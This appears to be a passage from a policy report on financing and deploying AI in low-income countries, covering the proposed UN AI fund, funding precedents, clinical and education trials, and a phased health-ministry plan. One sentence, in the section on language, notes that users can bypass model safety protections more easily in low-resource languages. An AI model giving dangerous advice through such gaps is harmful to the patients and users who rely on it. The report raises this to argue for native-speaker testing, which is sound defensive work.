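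The AIDS fund had advantages that an AI fund would lack. It began during an epidemic that was killing millions of people a year, when drugs that could save them already existed. Its donors can also see results. The Global Fund's *Global Fund Report Shows Countries Fought to Protect Essential Health Services* (2026) credits the fund with helping to save 72 million lives.

Even with this record, the AIDS fund has to ask for money again every three years, and donors can give less. In November 2025 they initially pledged $11.3 billion of the $18 billion it wanted. Ibrahim, in *The Global Fund at a Crossroads*, calls the result substantial but too small to maintain current approaches. The fund was still $5.36 billion short in October 2026 (Sassmannshausen 2026, *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*). That shortfall is larger than the whole target for the AI fund, which would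 ask many of the same governments for money.

The AIDS fund has also relied on the United States for up to a third of its contributions. The AI fund probably can't, because the American government objects to a large UN role in AI. Without a donor that would have given a third of the money, the others would have to give 50% more to reach the same total.

Compulsory payments have brought in smaller sums but make planning easier. Every three years, richer members of the Montreal Protocol agree on a budget ($965 million for 2024–2026) and divide most of it using the same scale as the UN's regular dues. A factory owner in a developing country can then replace equipment knowing that money for the next stage is likely to arrive. But some governments pay their UN dues late or not at all, even though they are legally required to pay. Until a recent reform, the UN even had to return to its members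 "unspent" money that it had never received, as Ndhikwa reported for the Namibian broadcaster NBC.

The Cali Fund is the closest precedent for a voluntary contribution from technology companies. Governments launched it in February 2025 so that companies profiting from genetic data, such as drug and cosmetics makers, could help pay for conservation. Large companies that use such data are supposed to give 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, but no international rule requires it. Supporters hoped for as much as $1 billion a year. The first payment came nine months after the launch, from a small British start-up. Bigger companies may eventually join, and AI developers may care more about their reputation in poor countries than cosmetics makers do. But a fund that needs money in 2027 shouldn't rely on voluntary contributions like these.

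These five cases suggest that governments will give billions to a cause they care about, while companies give little if their competitors can stay out. They aren't a reliable basis for a forecast, partly because people forget funds that never raised anything. For an AI fund without American support, a few hundred million dollars would be a good first round. Governments could raise more by making the technology contribution compulsory in their own countries, as France did with the ticket charge. Some would hesitate because the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies.

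### How funds fail

Organisers often announce large funds before anyone has agreed to pay into them. In early 2025 a summit in Rwanda resolved to create a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa, 20 times the UN's target. Its backers planned to combine public, private and charitable money but didn't say who would provide it. Guterres complained that several recent announcements had no clear source of funding. Such announcements can do harm, because a minister who expects a share of $60 billion may postpone a modest project that the government could have paid for itself, and other donors may assume Africa no longer needs their help. An announcement should therefore separate money that donors have committed in writing from money that organisers hope to raise.

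The Gates Foundation, the UN, the African fund and the African Development Bank's AI 10 Billion Initiative could also all end up financing AI projects in the same place. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the initiative is starting with five countries. If each funder has its own application form, audit and definition of success, a ministry with three AI specialists may have to assign one of them to the paperwork. Other countries could get nothing. Guterres calculated that even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, recent announcements might still miss 48 vulnerable states elsewhere. He proposed a forum where large donors would meet every three months, share their plans and agree on common measures of success. The forum would cost very little and could start before the fund does.

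Donors can also use their gifts to steer a country's choices. Guterres wants to avoid an "undue preponderance of commercial interests" in the fund, but in the same report he suggests that companies could supply services cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". Suppose a cloud company donates $5 million of computing time, a university builds its courses and software around it, and the credits run out after two years. The university must pay the full price or rebuild them with another supplier. The donation may also have cost the company far less than $5 million. The fund should value such gifts at the lowest price any supplier offers, and accept only those that let recipients move their data and software to a competitor.

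Outsiders may also be unable to see what private funds do. Anthropic will own its public benefit fund outright as a limited liability company, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). An American foundation must publish its tax returns and pay out a minimum share of its assets each year, usually about 5%. On $48 billion, that would be $2.4 billion a year. Anthropic's fund has neither duty. It may still give generously and publish more than the law requires, but a government planning a five-year programme can't rely on that.

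### A new fund or an existing one?

A new fund needs a board, staff, audit rules and agreements with every donor before it can make a grant. The UN already has the Joint SDG Fund, a pooled fund with a programme for digital projects, and the World Bank manages dozens of funds for other organisations. With aid falling, donors have good reason to ask why AI needs a separate fund. Developing countries already face a confusing number of climate funds, and AI funding could repeat that problem. AI projects are also usually part of larger programmes. A tool that reads chest X-rays is part of a tuberculosis programme, so the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria may be better placed to judge it than a committee of AI experts.

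Guterres argues that the existing funds don't fit the task. He cites the UN's Advisory Body, which found in 2024 that none had both the scale and the mandate to pay for basic AI capacity. UN funds such as the Joint SDG Fund have little AI expertise, struggle to raise private money and don't always pay governments directly. A health fund also has no reason to finance a national computing centre that farmers, teachers and tax officials would share. Donors could fill most of these gaps by changing an existing fund's rules and hiring specialists. The existing funds' lack of scale is a weaker argument for creating a new one, since the proposed fund has no money.

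A separate AI account inside an existing institution would probably be the best start. Such an account can be set up quickly when donors are willing. The World Bank's board approved the Pandemic Fund in June 2022, and the fund announced its first grants 13 months later. The AI account would need its own technical panel and equal voting power for donors and recipients, and the host institution would have to accept both in writing.

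Guterres's successor could ask for $300 million instead of $3 billion and offer ten countries $30 million each over three years. Six governments each giving $15 million a year would provide $270 million over that period, and foundations could add the other $30 million. The plan wouldn't depend on the United States or on voluntary payments from technology companies. Nobody has yet published a price for basic AI capacity, so the ten countries' accounts would also give donors their first real figures for deciding whether the other 82 need $1 billion, $3 billion or much more.

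## Making AI useful in low-income countries

A grant for AI achieves little until it helps a nurse treat a child better or a farmer plant at a better time. Whether it does depends heavily on what the clinic or farmer already has, so a government should check this before buying anything.

### Where a country stands

In the United Nations report that proposed the Global Fund for AI, Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity.

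| Tier | What a typical country has | Main steps to the next tier |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and internet, very few experts, little usable data | A minimum capacity, a strategy with a timetable, a national AI centre |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic compute in a university or ministry; pilots in health, farming or schools | More compute, and a few priority uses that prove their value |
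| 2, "AI ready" | A national data centre or computing cluster; some start-ups | AI in wider economic planning; money for start-ups; working legal protections |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | Stable power and internet; AI in wide use in firms and public services | The hardware and skills to train large models |
| 4, "AI developers" | Its own foundation models and frontier research | None |

To leave tier 0, a country needs the "minimum irreducible capacity" that Guterres wants the Global Fund for AI to pay for. This includes the ability to reuse models that others have trained, but not the ability to train a large one. He suggests a small amount of local computing power, supplemented by cloud services.

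The tiers are a rough guide. Guterres describes them in words, such as a "small but growing pool" of professionals, so two assessors could easily put the same country in different tiers. A single label also hides large differences within a country. The main hospital in the capital may have excellent software while clinics 100 km away keep paper records. A health ministry planning an AI tool for those clinics needs to know how many hours a day they have power, how many visits they record and who would repair a broken tablet.

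Only about seven of the least developed countries, or 16%, had a national AI strategy in 2024. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a transcript from the Geneva Dialogue, a Costa Rican co-chair quoted a newer figure from the Scientific Panel, which found that fewer than a third of developing countries have a strategy. That figure includes much richer countries, so it doesn't show whether the poorest have caught up. Guterres notes that many countries with a strategy have no clear plan for carrying it out.

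The co-chair also said that 5G networks covered 12% of people in Africa in 2025, compared with 70% in Asia and the Pacific. The gap matters less than it seems, because much older networks can carry text messages and short voice recordings.

### Several routes to capacity

The Scientific Panel published its second thematic brief, on capacity-building, just before the Barbados summit in November 2026. Its main finding is that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models. They can use existing systems, run or adapt open-weight models, or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The Panel notes that how frontier models affect national productivity is still uncertain. Applications designed for specific tasks in health and farming have already brought documented benefits, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

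The Panel also found that data can be reused more than any other investment in AI, yet attracts the least money. For example, a set of 1,000 questions about pregnancy, written and answered by midwives in Chichewa, can test current and future models from any developer, whereas a chip bought for the same project will be out of date in about five years. A country can adapt an open language model at modest cost using rented compute and well-chosen local data.

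According to the brief's figures, reported in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026), about 2 billion people, 24% of the world's population, were still offline in 2026. In the second quarter of that year, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. The Panel warns that use alone doesn't guarantee better results.

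Language is one reason AI is less useful in low-income countries. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* explains that the languages of poorer countries are underrepresented online, so developers have less text in them to train on. The Panel found that models perform considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French. Users can also get past a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text, so a chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose that it would refuse to recommend in English.

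The Panel points to tests developed with native speakers as a way for governments to find such problems before the public does. The speakers should write questions the way patients or farmers would ask them, including in dialect, because translated English questions are often tidier than real ones. They should also try some harmful requests, and score the answers without knowing which model produced them. If a model gets 70% of 400 questions right, its true score is probably between about 65% and 75%, which is precise enough to show a large gap if it scores 90% in English. Only 39% of OECD members require a risk assessment before they deploy AI in the public sector, so a poor country that ran such tests would be more careful than many rich ones.

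### A trial in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on AI in African primary care comes from Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of its patients. A tool called AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads their notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

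*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. The doctors judged only what the officers had written down, and AI Consult prompts officers to write better notes. An officer who asked about a fever but forgot to record it could appear to have made a mistake. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

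Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

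These raw percentages slightly favour the control group, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The tool may have helped a little or not at all, and a large benefit is unlikely.

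AI Consult did improve the officers' notes, and experts more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The tool made no clear difference to whether they prescribed antibiotics correctly. Officers with the tool identified slightly fewer people as at risk of diabetes. The researchers found no serious harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

This may be partly because officers often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. Newer models are much more capable than GPT-4o and would probably give better advice, but patients won't benefit if officers don't act on it.

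Michigan Public (2026) reports a case in which AI Consult seems to have mattered a great deal. A clinical officer called Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits the tool with prompting her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. This doesn't contradict the trial, because such cases are rare and a trial that follows patients for 14 days would miss most of the benefit of finding a heart defect early.

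### Pupils, shopkeepers and farmers

The most encouraging education trial took place in Nigeria. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, guided by teachers. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. The control group had no extra lessons, however, so some of the gain may have come from additional time with a teacher. The World Bank team equates the overall gains to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, an estimate that is high partly because pupils learn so little in an ordinary year.

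AI can also make pupils learn less. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 secondary pupils in Turkey different kinds of help with maths practice. Compared with pupils who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it, probably because they had been copying its answers. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided this harm. A ministry that hands out a general chatbot because the Nigerian trial succeeded could therefore leave pupils learning less.

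AI business advice has had mixed effects. Otis and colleagues gave 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs either an AI mentor on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. On average, the mentor made no difference to revenue or profit. Businesses already doing well improved by roughly 15%, while struggling ones did about 8% worse. The owners chose which questions to ask and which advice to follow, and those with stronger businesses may have chosen better. If AI advice generally works like this, spreading it could widen the gap between successful and struggling businesses.

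The evidence on farmers is less direct. In a trial in 250 Indian villages, Burlig and colleagues found that farmers changed how much they planted and spent when they received a forecast of when the monsoon would start. That forecast didn't come from an AI model. In 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers. The trial is good reason to expect farmers to act on an accurate forecast, but it didn't measure how much the AI forecasts raised their incomes.

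### What a trial can't show about a whole country

The health ministry in the earlier example handles 50 million consultations a year. If AI Consult's estimated effect held for all of them, it would prevent 250,000 treatment failures a year. At the trial's cost of 4 cents per patient, the model would cost $2 million a year, or $8 for each failure prevented. But the trial's results are consistent with anything from 650,000 fewer failures a year to 50,000 more.

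Penda is also unlike most clinics in the poorest countries. It has had electronic records since 2017, and before it used AI, it added simple reminders based on fixed rules. Together with other improvements, these reminders raised the share of care that followed national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within 12 months. A clinic with paper records would have to buy computers and train its staff before it could use AI Consult, and might gain more from the simple reminders than from the AI. But such a clinic also has more mistakes to correct, so a good AI tool could help it more than AI Consult helped Penda.

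A benefit in one place can also cause problems elsewhere. If AI refers more infants to heart specialists in a country that has only two, the queue gets longer. If better forecasts lead every farmer in a region to grow more maize, the price may fall. Trials that compare people within one town or clinic network usually miss these effects. Researchers could detect more of them by introducing a tool district by district, in random order, and comparing whole districts.

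### Programmes under way

The programmes that are supposed to spread AI have published many more targets than results.

The UN-supported network of capacity-building centres began with a call by Saudi Arabia and Kenya. dig.watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists the 14 countries that had nominated institutions by the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Only four of them, Ethiopia, Guinea, Rwanda and Senegal, were least developed countries. By July, more than 20 countries had nominated institutions, but a nomination only shows that a government has chosen an institution. The network should publish how many people each centre trains and what those trainees are doing a year later.

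The AI 10 Billion Initiative is planned to be much larger. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched it in Nairobi in February 2026. In each country, they plan to study where AI could raise productivity, prepare projects for financing, and bring governments and investors together. UNDP (2026) announced in October that they would begin with five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027. At that point, officials were still meeting to move the initiative "from launch to delivery".

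The initiative's organisers hope to "orchestrate" $1 billion a year for ten years and contribute to 25 million jobs. That is $400 per job, about enough for a basic laptop, so most of the jobs would have to come from other people's investment. "Orchestrate" also suggests that much of the $1 billion a year will not be the organisers' own money. They should report separately what they spend, what others invest, and how much of that outside investment would have happened anyway.

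China helps mainly through training and open-weight models. In its September 2024 capacity-building plan, it promised ten workshops and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. Chinese companies' free open-weight models have probably reached far more people, but they don't come with training or engineering help.

The American government has moved from giving aid towards promoting exports. In September 2024 the State Department and eight technology companies announced over $100 million for AI in developing countries. In July 2025 a new administration closed the main American aid agency and ordered a programme to promote complete packages of American chips, models and software abroad. These packages could save a ministry years of work, but they are designed to win customers for American firms and will suit countries that can pay.

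Companies also run their own projects. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced $50 million in money and technical help to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The project is a good opportunity to fill the gap left by the Penda trial. Agweyu and colleagues calculated that detecting modest differences in rare outcomes, such as deaths, would require more than 100,000 patients. A thousand clinics could supply that many within weeks, if the organisers randomly chose which clinics started first.

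### Three years in a tier 0 country

Whitehead (2026) reports in *African Countries Should Start With the Problem, Not the Technology* that a member of the Scientific Panel argues that African countries should identify their communities' problems before deciding what data, infrastructure and technology to acquire. In a hypothetical country of 12 million people, nurses in 400 rural clinics treat most sick children without a doctor. Observers find that only half of the children get the treatment national guidelines recommend. The health ministry decides to raise that share, starting with 80 clinics.

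| Period | Work | Go on if | Change course if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | Measure current treatment in 80 clinics; check power, internet and records; write a short strategy with one priority and a budget | The ministry names an official who is responsible for the result | Lack of medicine or staff, not wrong decisions, causes most of the failures |
| Months 7–12 | Install tablets with electronic records and simple reminders; have nurses write 1,000 test questions in the two main languages | At least 70 clinics record nine visits out of ten, and one model scores within five points of its English result | Clinics are often offline, or every model fails in one of the languages |
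| Year 2 | Add an AI tool in 40 of the 80 clinics, chosen by lot | Correct treatment is at least six points higher in the clinics with AI, with no sign of serious harm | There is no clear difference: keep the reminders and drop the AI |
| Year 3 | Expand to all 400 clinics; replace the model with a competitor's for a week as a test | Nurses use the tool in 70% of visits, and the national budget covers the running costs | Use falls when outside trainers leave |

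If observers watch 50 consultations in each of the 80 clinics, the second-year trial has about a 90% chance of detecting a rise in correct treatment from 50% to 60%, as long as the clinics don't differ too much. Watching more children in fewer clinics would be less reliable, because children at the same clinic see the same nurses.

The price of the AI is unlikely to determine whether the project continues. In the third year, 400 clinics that each see 40 patients a day would have about 4 million visits. At 4 cents a visit, the model would cost $160,000, compared with $240,000 for internet connections at $50 a month per clinic and $360,000 for three $300 tablets per clinic. Training and repairs would cost extra.

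The ministry can run its 1,000 questions on each new model within days and switch if one does better, so it won't be stuck with an obsolete model when the plan reaches the last clinic after three years. The slow parts of the plan are the records, the connections and the nurses' habits, and a better model won't do much to speed them up.

By the end, the country would have rented compute, usable data, a small skilled team and experience adapting other people's models. That would put it in tier 1 even if the AI tool had failed its trial. The ministry should therefore report the country's progress through the tiers separately from whether children get better treatment.

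### How projects fail

**Some pilots never expand.** A donor usually pays for a pilot in well-run clinics and sends its own engineers to help. When the grant ends, nobody has budgeted for the next 300 clinics, which are harder to help. Penda's experience shows why this support matters. Officers had to click a button to open the first version of AI Consult, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version ran automatically, and its effect grew after Penda began encouraging officers to use it. A tool that improves care by ten percentage points when nurses use it will improve it by only two if they use it in a fifth of visits. Pilots should include some badly connected clinics from the start, and the finance ministry should agree in advance what result would lead it to pay for expansion.

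The $11 million budget in the previous section included about $3 million for 32 AI chips and their building, power and repairs. Over five years, that is about $2.10 per chip per hour if the chips run constantly. If the same chips rent for $2.50 an hour, buying is cheaper only when the owner keeps them busy at least 86% of the time. A new AI centre with 25 staff might keep them busy 20% of the time.

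Countries still have reasons to own some hardware. Local servers keep patients' records in the country and still work if a foreign government cuts off access to cloud services, but a few are enough for that. For larger jobs, several countries could share chips. Xinhua reported that participants in the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of chips, to which governments, businesses and philanthropies would all contribute. One country's engineers could then use the chips while another's were cleaning their data.

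**Emigration of trained staff.** If a government trains 100 engineers and loses a fifth of those remaining each year, it will have 51 after three years. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes high turnover and sustained emigration among clinical staff in sub-Saharan Africa. Guterres suggests giving graduates incentives to stay and asking experts who have emigrated to help from abroad. Governments could require graduates to work in the country for several years, but this punishes people whom the state may be unable to pay properly. It is safer to plan for some departures by training more people than the project needs, keeping good written instructions and choosing tools that a new nurse can learn in a day.

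**Dependence on foreign suppliers.** The Scientific Panel warned in July that countries that get AI from foreign suppliers can still end up "losing practical control" over its safeguards and how well it suits local needs, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UN scientific panel warns of AI concentration but UN's vision entrenches it*. The article adds that domestic data centres don't solve this if they still rely on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models.

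Few poor countries can avoid foreign suppliers altogether, but they can make suppliers easier to replace. Penda's engineers put their clinical guidance in written instructions to a general model instead of retraining it, so they can switch to another company's model. A ministry can do the same, keep its records in a format other software can read, and own its test questions. It should also practise switching while its current supplier's service still works, because an untested backup may fail when clinics need it.
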